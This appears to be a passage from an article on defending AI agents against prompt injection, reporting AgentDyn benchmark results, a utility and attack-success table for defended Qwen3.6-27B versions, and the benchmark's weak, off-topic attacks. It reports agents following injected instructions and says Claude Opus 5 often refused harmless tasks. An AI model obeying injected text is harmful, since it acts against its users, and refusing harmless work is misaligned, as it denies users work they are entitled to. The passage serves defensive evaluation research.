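The benchmark also rules out asking the user for confirmation, one of the remedies discussed above. Agents often stopped to ask, so Li and colleagues told them to complete every task without asking. The benchmark's scores therefore don't reflect any protection a defence would gain from confirmation.

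Newer models show that resisting injections doesn't have to reduce utility this much. Chen and colleagues ran AgentDyn on Qwen3.6-27B:

| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | Utility, no attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.7% | 22.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 76.7% | 4.8% |
| SecPO | 71.7% | 0% |

The difference in utility is only three tasks out of 60. In the same tests, GPT-5.5 completed 83.3% and Claude Opus 5 only 70.0%, although Opus 5 is far more capable than Qwen. Chen and colleagues found that Opus 5 often refused harmless tasks, which explains much of its low score.

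AgentDyn's attacks are easier to recognize than Dana's email would be. Li and colleagues paired every attacker goal with every user task in the same group, so most injections have nothing to do with what the user wants. They acknowledge that these attacks are weak against recent models. An agent can do well on AgentDyn by following only the instructions that help with the user's task. This wouldn't help with the refund, because a false approval fits the manager's request as well as a real one.
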